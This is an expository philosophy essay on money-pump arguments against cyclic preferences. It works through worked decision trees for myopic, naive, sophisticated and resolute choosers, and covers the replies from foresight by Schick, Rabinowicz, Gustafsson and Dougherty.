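# Money pumps and the rationality of refusing attractive offers when you predict your own later choices

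## Preferences, decision trees and four ways of choosing over time

A money pump is a series of offers that leads a person to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knows all the offers in advance and follows her preferences at every step. The idea dates from 1955 and belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit with her beliefs and preferences. Many decision theorists treat a money pump as evidence that the preferences that make it possible are irrational. The usual reply is that a person who sees where the offers lead will refuse one of them, even though it looks good on its own.

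Refusals of this kind are common. Someone turns down a cigarette she would enjoy because she expects to smoke the whole packet, or leaves a novel closed at eleven at night because she knows she would still be reading at three. The one cigarette or the first chapter would be fine on its own, but she refuses it to avoid her own later choice to continue.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Most philosophers understand a preference as a judgement. To prefer X to Y is to find X more desirable, or more worth choosing, all things considered. Some economists identify preference with choice behaviour, as Steele and Stefánsson note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A person can choose against her own preference only if preferences are judgements.

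The formal definitions start from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≽. An agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. She is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when both hold. If neither holds, she has a preferential gap, which can happen when she is unable to rank the options. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. An agent with a preference cycle, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, violates this condition. A milder violation is to prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C, which is intransitive but not cyclic.

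A sensible person can have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who chooses between three cups, A, B and C, which contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, to keep her intake down, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between A and C, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A.

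The drinker has a familiar kind of reason for each of her three preferences. She compares cups by taste and sugar intake, and lets intake decide only when she notices no difference in taste. Two differences in taste that are each too small to notice add up to one that she does notice. Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* that preferences can form a cycle whenever someone gives one consideration priority over another but ignores small differences in the first, even without any miscalculation.

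The coffee example shows how a reasonable person can come to have cyclic preferences, but it leaves open whether she ought to give them up. The philosopher John Broome, whose view Steele and Stefánsson report, holds that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. On his view, if a preference is a judgement about what is better, at least one of the drinker's three judgements must be wrong, however natural each seems.

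### Sourings, and why a preference is worth a small payment

To turn a cycle into a loss, the person making the offers has to offer a worse version of one of the options. Gustafsson calls this a souring. A souring of A, written A⁻, is exactly like A except that it is surely worse in one respect the agent cares about. That respect is usually money, so that A⁻ is the one-lump cup minus a cent, but it could also be a minute's wait. By definition, the agent prefers A to A⁻.

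Money-pump arguments also need to assume that if an agent strictly prefers A to B, she still prefers some souring of A to B. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that a strict preference always has some margin. If the drinker prefers one lump to two, she should be willing to give up something, perhaps very little, to get the one-lump cup. Her preferences then include A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, where A⁻ is the soured version of A.

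Without the assumption, an agent with cyclic preferences could say that she prefers A to B but would never give up anything to get A, and no money pump could start. That answer is hard to reconcile with a strict preference, since a person who would give up nothing to get A instead of B seems indifferent between them. The definition also allows for someone who puts money before everything else, so that even a cent outweighs any difference between two cups of coffee, because the souring can be in some respect that matters less to her than the coffee does.

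### A Saturday in two steps

A decision tree shows the choices an agent may face, in order. The branches at each choice node are her options, and each path ends in a final outcome. Some trees also contain chance nodes, where chance determines which branch is followed. A plan specifies what to do at every choice node the agent can reach while following it.

This small decision tree is an invented example. At noon on a Saturday, Nora can stay in and read, go to a first-aid class, or have lunch with friends. The class and the lunch both last until four, when she has a second choice. After the class, she can go home or sit the exam for a certificate. After lunch, she can go home or move on to a bar with her friends. The numbers give the value she places on each way of spending the day, first at noon and then at four, when she will be tired of studying or cheerful with company.

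```


at noon   at four
noon --+-- read at home                    6         -
       |
       +-- class -- four --+-- home        4         7
       |                   +-- exam       10         5
       |
       +-- lunch -- four --+-- home        8         4
                           +-- bar         2         9
```

Nora knows the whole tree, including the right-hand column. What she does depends on how she reasons.

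Suppose she is a myopic chooser, who judges each offer as if it were the only one. At noon she asks what each activity would be worth if she went home afterwards. Lunch is worth 8, reading 6 and the class 4, so she goes to lunch. At four she again considers only the current choice and goes on to the bar. She ends up with the outcome she ranked lowest at noon, worth 2.

A naive chooser looks ahead, picks the best complete plan and starts on it without asking whether she will keep to it. At noon the best plan is the class followed by the exam, worth 10, so Nora goes to the class. At four she compares the remaining plans. Going home is now worth 7 to her and the exam only 5, so she goes home. By her noon preferences, her day is worth 4, less than if she had stayed in with her book. Steele and Stefánsson treat "naive" and "myopic" as names for one approach. Gustafsson distinguishes them, and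 in this tree they lead to different first choices.

Sophisticated choice starts with predicting one's own later choices, usually by backward induction. One works out what one would choose at the last node, uses that to work out the choice at the node before, and so on back to the first. Nora starts with her four o'clock choice. After the class she would go home, because 7 is more than 5. After lunch she would go to the bar, because 9 is more than 4. She can therefore cross out the exam and the early return from lunch. At noon, then, she treats class as class followed by home, worth 4, and lunch as lunch followed by the bar, worth 2. She stays in and reads, which is worth 6. She uses the four o'clock column to predict her later choice and the noon column to judge what it would lead to. She turns down lunch even though it would have been worth 8 if she could have counted on herself to go home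 afterwards.

Rabinowicz says that the sophisticated chooser needs a robust trust in her own future rationality. She must expect to act on her preferences at each later node, and she must be such that she would still expect this if she got there.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan she judges best and carries it out, even when she would have chosen differently without the plan. If Nora is resolute, she goes to the class, notices at four that she would now rather go home, and sits the exam anyway. Her day is worth 10 by her preferences at noon, more than any of the other three days. But at four she takes an option worth 5 to her when she could take one worth 7.

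Most of the differences between the four choosers come from Nora's change of mind. If the noon numbers had held all day, the naive, the sophisticated and the resolute chooser would all have sat the exam. Only the myopic chooser would have missed it, because the class looks poor when considered without the exam.

With cyclic preferences, the approaches can lead to different choices even if the agent never changes her mind. Numbers can't represent these preferences, because if A has a higher number than B, and B a higher number than C, then C cannot have a higher number than A. The coffee drinker also has no best plan in the ordinary sense, since for every cup there is another that she prefers. To let her choose naively at all, Gustafsson uses a weaker rule, which excludes an option X only if some available option Y is preferable to X and to everything that X is preferable to. Suppose the drinker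 chooses among A, A⁻, B and C, and prefers C to A⁻ just as she prefers it to A. The rule then excludes A⁻, because she prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only option to which she prefers A⁻. A, B and C remain. Backward induction runs into this difficulty less often. When each node has only two branches, her predictions reduce every choice to a comparison of two outcomes, and she knows which of any two cups she prefers.

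### Separability

Resolute Nora sits the exam because of the plan she made at noon. A second woman has the same tastes at four o'clock, but she wandered into the class by accident and had no plan. Both can go home or sit the exam, and both assign a value of 7 to going home and 5 to sitting the exam. Is it rational for Nora to sit the exam and for the other woman to leave?

In Gustafsson's version of the principle of separability, what is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from it. Options she has already passed up make no difference, and neither does the mere fact that she once adopted a plan. Separability therefore rules out resolute choice and permits the other three approaches. Defenders of resolute choice reject the principle.

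Satisfying separability does little to recommend a way of choosing. The myopic and naive choosers both satisfy it, because neither looks backwards, but both ignore information they have. The myopic chooser ignores part of what lies ahead of her, and the naive chooser counts on following a path that she could have predicted she would leave. Of the four, only the sophisticated chooser satisfies separability and also uses everything she knows about her own future choices.

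Nora may care at four o'clock about having kept her resolution. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a concern of this kind belongs in the description of the outcomes. The exam would then be worth more than 5 to her at four, and if it were worth more than 7, she would prefer to sit it. Resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only if she still prefers to go home after counting everything she cares about, including her resolution.

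### Two senses in which a later choice can be bad

At noon, Nora predicts that she will later make a choice she regards as bad, and the coffee drinker might do the same. But their predictions are of different kinds, and arguments that work for one case often fail for the other.

At noon Nora prefers the exam to going home after the class, but at four she will prefer going home. Her later choice is bad by her present preferences but good by the ones she will have when she makes it. Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), gives the example of a person who wants to save for a decent retirement. Whenever an opportunity to save comes close, she prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence before she starts saving. She prefers the larger, later reward only until the smaller one is close.

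The coffee drinker's preferences do not change. Suppose she had a one-lump cup (A), gave it up earlier, now holds a two-lump cup (B), and can pay a cent to have one lump again (A⁻). She pays, and she is right to, given that she has always preferred A⁻ to B. Her choice is bad only by her preferences taken as a whole, since she also prefers A to A⁻ and she started with A. As Andreou points out, stable preferences are enough to produce a series of choices that serves a person badly.

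We can tell the cases apart by asking the agent, at the start, how she would want the last choice to go if she faced it. At noon, Nora hopes she will sit the exam. Before trading anything, the drinker would want to pay the cent if she ended up with two lumps. When Nora refuses the class, she is protecting her aims from a later judgement that she rejects, and we can ask why her judgement at noon should have more authority than her judgement at four. The drinker does not reject any of her later judgements. If she refuses an early trade, it is because choices she would endorse one by one add up to a loss.

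Both cases raise the question of whether it is rational to refuse the attractive offer, and the separate question of whether the preferences that make the refusal necessary are rational. Answering yes to one does not commit us to answering yes to the other. Steele and Stefánsson discuss Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he predicts that the sirens' song will change what he wants. They find it hard to deny that he chooses wisely, given his preferences. But some hold that he is not a model of rationality over the whole voyage, because sailing past unbound would have been better still and he could not rely on himself to do it.

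The debate about cyclic preferences involves the same division. Gustafsson grants that an agent with such preferences may choose rationally at the first node, given those preferences, and still end up paying for what she could have kept. He criticizes the preferences, which leave her with no better option. Rabinowicz agrees that such an agent can lose money even with foresight, but he doubts that the loss alone shows her preferences to be irrational. He thinks one must also ask whether they are well grounded, and a person who compares options in several respects at once may have good grounds for each preference in the cycle.

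## The original money pump and the reply from foresight

The earliest published money pump appears in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955). A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. the choice of being a full professor with a salary of $5,000 (A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. Like the coffee drinker, he has a sensible reason for each preference, and the three together form a cycle.

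Davidson and his co-authors first fault Mr. S. on grounds that don't involve trading. They hold that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and Mr. S. can't make one because, whichever post he takes, he prefers another. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, doubts that this condemns him. We know how Mr. S. would choose between any two posts, but a choice among all three may look different to him. Levy borrows an example from Broome, in which Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would seem cowardly if the alternative were the mountains. When he can choose among all three, he can happily go to Rome, which will seem cultured and not cowardly.

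If Mr. S. can settle on a post in some similar way, his cyclic preferences do him no harm in a single choice. A series of trades is more dangerous because he chooses between only two posts at a time.

### Three trades and sixty dollars

In the 1955 story, the department head knows what Mr. S. prefers. He offers Mr. S. B instead of C for $25, then A instead of B for another $25. Mr. S. pays both times and is about to leave when the department head calls him back, having just realised that Mr. S. would rather have C than A. The story ends there, with Mr. S. $50 poorer and about to receive a third offer. Davidson and colleagues credit the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" ten years later. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show that Mr. S. ends up paying for something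 he could have kept for free.

In Gustafsson's retelling, Mr. S.'s counterpart starts with the full professorship and comes back to it. Suppose that Mr. S. chooses myopically and holds contract A. The department head offers him C for $20. He prefers C to A, so he pays. He then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer. He could repeat the cycle and lose another $60 without going against his preferences.

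The fees must be small enough not to change his preferences. At the last step, for example, he must still prefer the full professorship minus $60 to the associate post minus $40.

The idea of using a sure loss to expose a fault in someone's attitudes is older than Mr. S. In work published in 1931, Frank Ramsey argued that a cunning bettor could offer a set of bets that would guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and *Money-Pump Arguments* treats it as a money pump for beliefs.

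### Solving the tree from the end

Now suppose that Mr. S. knows from the start which three offers will come and in which order, and that the offers stop as soon as he refuses one. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the first two swaps are free and the department head charges the whole $60 for the third. A⁻ is then the full professorship minus $60.

```
offer 1:        offer 2:        offer 3:
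C for A         B for C         A⁻ for B

start --+-- yes ----+-- yes ----+-- yes      A⁻
        |           |           +-- no       B
        |           +-- no                   C
        +-- no                               A
```

Mr. S. reasons by backward induction. If he held B and could swap it for A⁻, he would do so, because he prefers A⁻ to B. Accepting B for C would therefore lead to A⁻, while refusing would leave him with C. He prefers C to A⁻, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it leaves him with A, his original contract. He prefers C to A, so he accepts and ends up as an assistant professor at $6,000, having paid nothing.

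Mr. S. turns down B while holding C, although he prefers B to C, because he predicts that once he held B he would have no reason to refuse A⁻. His choice is therefore between ending up with C and ending up with A⁻. He prefers C, so refusing B is consistent with his preferences. Nora refused lunch for a similar reason, but she expected her preferences to change during the afternoon, while Mr. S. expects his to stay the same.

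The solution assumes that Mr. S. prefers C to A⁻, which doesn't follow from the cycle itself. For most people it would follow by transitivity, since C is better than A and A is better than A⁻. But Mr. S. violates transitivity, so he can't appeal to it here. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, simply assume that someone who prefers C to A also prefers C to A⁻. This is hard to deny, because it would be odd if taking $60 away from the less attractive of two contracts made it the more attractive one.

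Rabinowicz also works out what happens if the premise is false. Mr. S. would then accept A⁻ at the end, and would also accept B on the way to it, since he prefers A⁻ to C. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to A⁻. He prefers A to A⁻, so he would refuse that offer and keep his professorship. Where he stops depends on the premise, but he avoids the loss either way.

The same holds for longer series of offers, as Rabinowicz briefly argues. An agent who uses backward induction correctly predicts where her first trade will lead. If she makes that trade, she must prefer the eventual result to what she already has. So she never ends up with something she likes less than her starting point, however many options are in the cycle and however many times the other party plans to repeat it. Charging a fee for every trade doesn't change this. With a $20 fee per trade, Mr. S. would pay once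 for C, which he couldn't have kept for free, and then stop.

Critics of backward induction ask why Mr. S. should trust himself to choose rationally at a point he could only have reached by choosing irrationally. This worry has little force in a tree this small. He can hold B only by making a mistake, but his choice between B and A⁻ is the last one, so he has no later choices to predict. A more important feature of the tree is that a refusal ends the offers. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, agrees that foresight protects an agent against the standard pump, but not against one that Rabinowicz designed, in which the offers keep coming.

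### Schick's reply

The philosopher Frederic Schick made the classic reply in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). In a line Rabinowicz quotes, Schick says that someone with cyclic preferences "need not act as if he wore blinders." Such a person may foresee where the offers lead and turn one down, which stops the pump.

Later writers describe this refusal in different ways. In Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump*, the agent foresees the exploitation and refuses to trade at all. Levy's Mr. S. pays for two trades, realizes what is happening and refuses any more. Backward induction supports neither refusal in the tree above. If Mr. S. refused every trade, he would be left with A when he could safely have had C. If he refused only the last, he would be left with B when he could have had A⁻, which he prefers. Expecting to go round again would give him a reason to refuse A⁻, but the tree ends there.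 His preferences support refusing the middle trade, before he has lost anything.

Schick also argued that several deals together need not be worth the sum of their separate values. Rabinowicz applies the point to bets offered all at once. The woman with the rain tickets may think each ticket fairly priced and still refuse the pair, because she can add up what the pair will cost her.

Suppose Mr. S would pay up to $100 to have B instead of C, up to $100 to have A instead of B, and up to $240 to have C instead of A. Taken alone, the free swap of C for B is worth $100 to him, and the swap of B for A⁻ is worth $40, the $100 he would pay for A minus the $60 fee. The two swaps seem to add up to a gain of $140, but together they turn C into A⁻, which he values at $300 less than C, so he has good reason to refuse the pair.

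But the department head never offers the two swaps as a package. When Mr. S. decides about B, he can still refuse A⁻ later, so he can't reject B just because the two swaps are bad together. To justify rejecting B, he also needs to predict that he would make the second swap if he made the first. So Schick's point about adding values gives advice about each offer only when combined with backward induction.

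Even if Mr. S. avoids the pump by refusing an offer, his preferences may still be irrational. David Lewis thought the prospect of losing money was never the point of such arguments. In a passage that Levy quotes, Lewis says that there aren't many sneaky Dutchmen around, and that you can refuse to do business with one if you see him coming. He thinks the irrationality lies in holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Lewis was writing about bets, but Mr. S. seems open to a similar charge. Mr. S. thinks moving from C to A makes him worse off, but he can make the same move by going from C to B and then from B to A, and he counts each of those steps as an improvement.

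This is a contradiction only if two improvements in a row must add up to an improvement. Schick denies that values must add up this way, and for Mr. S. the assumption comes close to transitivity itself, so someone who doubts that preferences must be transitive has no reason to grant it. An actual money pump was supposed to have the advantage of showing the harm without assuming the disputed principle, but in the standard pump a person with foresight suffers no harm.

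### Why the agent has to know what is coming

Defenders of the original argument could reply that real people seldom know what someone will offer them next. Mr. S. might meet a department head who reveals one offer at a time, and then he would lose his $60 after all.

But people with ordinary preferences also lose money in this way. At noon, a woman sells her umbrella for $10 to a stranger who has seen the forecast. At two it is pouring, and she buys it back for $15. She has paid $5 for something she could have kept for free, but this doesn't show that her preferences are irrational, because the stranger knew more than she did. Rabinowicz therefore requires that the agent know at least as much as the person trying to exploit her, including any plan that person is following. If she still loses money, the loss may reveal something about her preferences.

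Some offers are merely probable, which puts them between full knowledge and complete surprise. Suppose Mr. S. is sure he will hear the first two offers, but the department head will offer him A⁻ in exchange for B only with probability *p*. If he trades C for B, he will end up with B if the last offer doesn't come and with A⁻ if it does.

He can't work out an ordinary expected utility here, since numbers can't represent his cycle. He can still compare each possible result with C, using the figures above, and weight the differences by their probabilities. B is worth $100 more to him than C, and A⁻ is worth $300 less. On this rule, he accepts B if

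(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 300,

which holds when *p* is less than one quarter. If the chance of the last offer is 10 per cent, he compares an expected gain of $90 with an expected loss of $30 and accepts. If the chance is 50 per cent, the gain is $50 and the loss $150, so he refuses and keeps C.

Surprisingly, a 10 per cent chance of the final offer makes him refuse earlier than a 50 per cent chance does. At 50 per cent he can safely swap A for C, because he knows he will stop there. At 10 per cent he knows he would go on to B and then finish with either B or A⁻. He prefers A to both, so he turns down the first offer and stays a full professor.

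If the offer of B is also uncertain, he may lose money even though he plans well. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that he is offered B and, once he holds B, a 10 per cent chance that he gets the last offer. He should swap A for C, since he will probably be able to keep C, which is worth $240 more to him than A. If he is then offered B, he should accept that too. In one case out of a hundred, he gets both later offers and ends up with A⁻.

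His loss in that case is bad luck. He took two gambles that were reasonable by his own standards, and the department head may have known no more than he did about which offers would come. The example supports Briggs's suggestion, mentioned in *Money-Pump Arguments*, that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, not which of them knows more. A loss counts against the preferences themselves only if the agent could foresee it from the start.

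### Trades over people who may never exist

A dispute in population ethics follows the same pattern. On some views, often called person-affecting, only the interests of particular people count. In a simple version, improving the life of someone who will exist anyway is good, but bringing a happy person into existence is neutral. Critics argue that anyone who holds such a view will accept trades that leave her poorer with nothing in return.

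Suppose that Ines holds the simple version, and that a certain child will never exist unless she chooses otherwise. Someone offers her one cent to switch to a future in which the child exists and is fairly happy. On her view, adding the child is neutral, so she accepts for the cent. Next, she can pay a dollar to make the child's life very happy instead. The child is now going to exist, and a much better life is easily worth a dollar, so she pays. She ends up 99 cents poorer, in a future that she ranks no higher than the one she started from.

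The obvious answer is that Ines should refuse the first trade if she expects to make the second. She can see that accepting the cent would leave her with a very happy child and 99 cents less. Her view is neutral between having that child and having no child, so she again decides based on the money and keeps what she has. If she thinks the second offer is only likely, her answer will depend on the probabilities and the exact form of her view, as it did for Mr. S.

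A third trade makes the case more awkward for Ines. Suppose that after paying the dollar, and before the child exists, she could accept one more cent to return to the future without the child. She would accept, and end up where she began but 98 cents poorer. The three trades have the structure of the standard pump, with the childless future as A, so backward induction leads to the same choices. Ines accepts the first cent and then refuses to pay the dollar, because she predicts that she would go on to choose the future without the child. Foresight saves her money, but the child has a fairly happy life instead of the very happy one it could have had for a dollar.

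Critics of the view answer the advice to refuse the first trade by distinguishing a local decision rule, which ignores the agent's future actions, from a global one, which selects an entire policy at once. Their argument is about local rules, and an agent following a local rule cannot reason, "I should refuse this because of what I would do next". A global rule that compares whole futures and ignores happy people who exist in only some of them faces other objections.

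Ines decides about one trade at a time, as a local rule would have her do, but she takes her own later choices into account, so sophisticated choice fits neither description. Defenders of person-affecting views can also point out that nobody should want to follow a purely local rule, whatever their ethics. Someone who followed one would see no point in studying for a job she hasn't got yet, or in buying food, since eating it is a separate action.

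The critics reply that they are asking how to rank outcomes, not how to act over time, and that the trades only illustrate a failure of transitivity. But then showing that Ines can lose money adds nothing to the argument, and the critics need another reason why her ranking should be transitive.

Her defenders can also offer a revised view that ranks the options in any given set transitively but lets the ranking of two futures depend on which others are available. On this view, comparing the three futures two at a time isn't enough to evaluate them, just as Maurice's preferences between pairs of holidays don't settle where he will go when he can choose among all three. To exploit someone who holds this view, the critics would have to argue that the set of available futures changes with each trade. She can answer that all three were available from the beginning, and that she knew this when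 the first offer came.

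## Money pumps that work on agents with foresight

The standard pump failed to take Mr. S.'s money because one refusal ended the offers. In 1995, Rabinowicz argued that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences. But in the autumn of 1997, while thinking about a draft of Sobel's paper, he found a pump that works on agents with foresight, which he published in 2000. In this pump, the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses.

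### An exploiter who keeps coming back

The department head now announces that he will make exactly three offers, each depending on which contract Mr. S. holds at the time. If Mr. S. holds A, he can swap it for C. If he holds C, he can swap it for B, and if he holds B, he can swap it for A⁻, which is again the full professorship minus $60.

```
offer 1        offer 2       offer 3

holds A --+-- yes: C --+-- yes: B --+-- yes   A⁻
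          |            |            +-- no    B
          |            +-- no:  C --+-- yes   B
          |                         +-- no    C
          |
          +-- no:  A --+-- yes: C --+-- yes   B
                       |            +-- no    C
                       +-- no:  A --+-- yes   C
                                    +-- no    A
```

Mr. S. would accept the last offer whatever he held, because it always gives him something he prefers and no offers follow it. At the second offer, if he holds C, accepting B leads to A⁻, while refusing means he takes B at the last offer and finishes with it. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he would accept. If he still holds A, accepting C leads to B and refusing leads to C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept here too. At the first offer, therefore, accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B. He accepts, makes all three swaps and finishes with his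 original job and $60 less.

He knows that he could keep A for free by refusing three times, but he also knows that he wouldn't refuse the third time, because he prefers C to A and no further offers would come. Refusing now would only take him two steps round the cycle instead of three, and he always prefers to be one step further on. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of options and any number of rounds, provided the fees never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

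In this pump, Mr. S. compares only A⁻ with B, B with C, and C with A. His choices therefore do not depend on the standard pump's extra premise that he prefers C to A⁻.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

The worry about self-trust raised by critics such as Ken Binmore, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden had little force in the standard pump but matters more in this one. To judge what refusing the first offer would lead to, Mr. S. has to predict two further choices. But if backward induction is right, refusing that offer is itself a mistake.

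Rabinowicz first answered that the series is short, so an agent who starts out firmly convinced of her own rationality could regard an earlier deviation as an isolated mistake. Dougherty objects that this covers only agents with that conviction. An agent who had refused two attractive offers in a row might well conclude that she was disposed to choose badly.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose Mr. S. expects that if he accepts the first offer, he will hold C, foolishly turn down B twice although he prefers it, and finish with C. He also expects that if he refuses the first offer, he will choose sensibly and finish with B. He should then refuse, and he gets B without paying. His prediction is consistent because, given that prediction, accepting would be a mistake, and all the foolish choices he predicts would come after it. To exclude the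 prediction, a defender of the pump must make the strong demand that a rational agent trust himself even after a lapse.

Rabinowicz therefore looked at what he calls BI-terminating trees, in which, at every node, backward induction recommends ending the series. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes one in which an agent with cyclic preferences defeats his own purposes. Suppose A⁺ is the full professorship plus a bonus, small enough that Mr. S. still prefers C to it. He holds A and can swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A⁺. Any refusal ends the series. He would refuse A⁺, because he prefers C. He would therefore refuse C when he held B, and so he refuses B at the start. He stays with A, although three swaps would have given him the same job with a bonus.

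Mr. S. misses out on money here, but nobody takes any from him. Gustafsson doesn't count a missed benefit as exploitation, because people with unobjectionable preferences sometimes can't avoid one. For example, an agent might get an endless series of offers of one more dollar. She can walk away at any point with what she has collected, but if she never does, she must return it all and pay a fee. Wherever she stops, she could have had a dollar more. She only prefers more money to less, so a missed dollar can't show that her preferences are irrational. Gustafsson therefore wants an argument against cyclic preferences to use a tree in which the agent pays. In 2001, Rabinowicz still thought this was impossible in a BI-terminating tree.

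### Paying at once

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents the decision tree that proved him wrong, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the Upfront Money Pump. Mr. S. again starts with A. The department head first offers to swap it for A⁻, which amounts to asking for $60 in return for nothing. If Mr. S. refuses, he can swap A for B, and if he refuses that too, he can swap A for C. This time the offers end as soon as he accepts one.

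```
offer 1:      offer 2:      offer 3:
A⁻ for A      B for A       C for A

start --+-- yes                          A⁻
        +-- no ----+-- yes               B
                   +-- no ----+-- yes    C
                              +-- no     A
```

Mr. S. would take C at the end, because he prefers it to A. If he refused B, he would therefore get C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. If he refused A⁻, he would therefore get B, and he prefers A⁻ to B. So he accepts A⁻ immediately, paying $60 to keep the job he already had.

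Foresight causes this loss, which only a sophisticated chooser suffers. A myopic Mr. S. would refuse to give away $60, refuse to swap A for B, and then accept C, ending up with a contract he prefers to his original one without paying anything. A naive Mr. S. would also keep his money, because every plan he might think best begins with refusing A⁻. The sophisticated Mr. S. accepts an offer that looks bad for the same kind of reason that Nora turned down a lunch that looked good, since she predicted where it would lead.

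Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can defend Mr. S.'s choice with less self-trust than backward induction normally needs. They assume that at any point he can reach by choosing rationally, he is still rational and still trusts himself to be rational at any later point he can reach in the same way. They assume nothing about what he would do after a mistake. The proof is as follows.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is rational to refuse A⁻. Mr. S. then faces the offer of B with his rationality and his self-trust intact.
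2. Suppose that it is rational to refuse B as well. He would then expect to choose rationally at the last offer, which means taking C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B is irrational after all.
3. It follows that if refusing A⁻ is rational, he would take B next, and he can predict this. But he prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing A⁻ is irrational, which contradicts the first supposition.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying is clearly rational if Mr. S. expects that he would otherwise take B, as he well might. This is their reply to a sceptic who might suspect that paying is irrational too, leaving Mr. S. with no rational option.

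Mr. S. can't avoid this pump by predicting that he would choose foolishly later, as he could with the earlier one. Suppose he expects that after refusing A⁻ he would foolishly turn down both B and C, and so keep A. Refusing A⁻ would then be rational, so his foolish choices would follow a rational one, which the weaker assumption rules out. In the pump with repeated offers, the foolish choices he predicted could all come after a mistake, where the weaker assumption doesn't apply.

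The same design works for longer cycles. The exploiter first asks for a payment to leave things as they are, then offers the other options in order, starting with the one just below the agent's own. It also works for very large sums, if a cent never reverses any of the agent's preferences, however much he might already have to pay. Counting back from the end of the series, the offers are then C for one cent, B for two, A for three, C for four, and so on. Mr. S. prefers each offer to the one that would come after it, so he accepts the first, which is the job he already has for $1,000,000.02. The department head has to make only one of the more than a hundred million offers in the series.

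Few people would keep the same preferences between jobs at costs of that size, so the million dollars is best read as an illustration. Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on the amount, since he holds, as Schick did, that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the argument from cyclic preferences to preferences for or against bets with unknown odds. Like the earlier work, they avoid assuming that a rational agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person who dislikes ambiguity would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Elga and Gustafsson argue that, under general conditions,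 such a person will give up for no gain something she could have kept for free.

### A pump that needs no prediction

Dougherty tries to avoid the dispute about self-trust. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has one pint of each. Mr Whippee will offer her three trades, and he will make each offer whether or not she accepts the others. She can swap a pint of vanilla and a small fee for a pint of strawberry, then a pint of strawberry for one of chocolate, and then a pint of chocolate for one of vanilla.

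The table gives her final holdings for each way she might respond to the other two offers.

| What she does with the other two trades | If she accepts strawberry for vanilla | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only chocolate for strawberry | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
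| Accepts only vanilla for chocolate | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, if Jones accepts, she ends up with a pint of strawberry in place of the pint of vanilla and the fee she would have if she refused. She prefers this, so she has reason to accept, whatever she expects to do later. The same comparison favours each of the other trades, so she accepts all three and finishes with the three pints she started with, minus the fee. She can foresee this outcome, but no prediction about her later choices gives her a reason to refuse the current trade.

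Dougherty admits that his argument applies to fewer cases than Rabinowicz's. It needs goods that come in units, so it doesn't cover Mr. S., who can't hold one professorship of each rank. It also needs preferences between flavours that stay the same however much ice cream Jones has. Someone whose preferences stopped being cyclic once she had two pints would be safe from this pump, though her preferences between single pints seem just as odd.

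The argument also assumes that no trade affects whether Jones accepts the others. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the rest, and accepting it would cause her to accept the rest, she should compare the top left cell of the table with the bottom right one, and refuse. Dougherty thinks the assumption holds if Jones's choices don't change her preferences and she always decides based on those preferences alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because an earlier choice might make her less rational later. She might then turn down a trade precisely because she preferred to accept it. So Dougherty still needs an assumption about Jones's later choices, even though Jones doesn't have to predict them.

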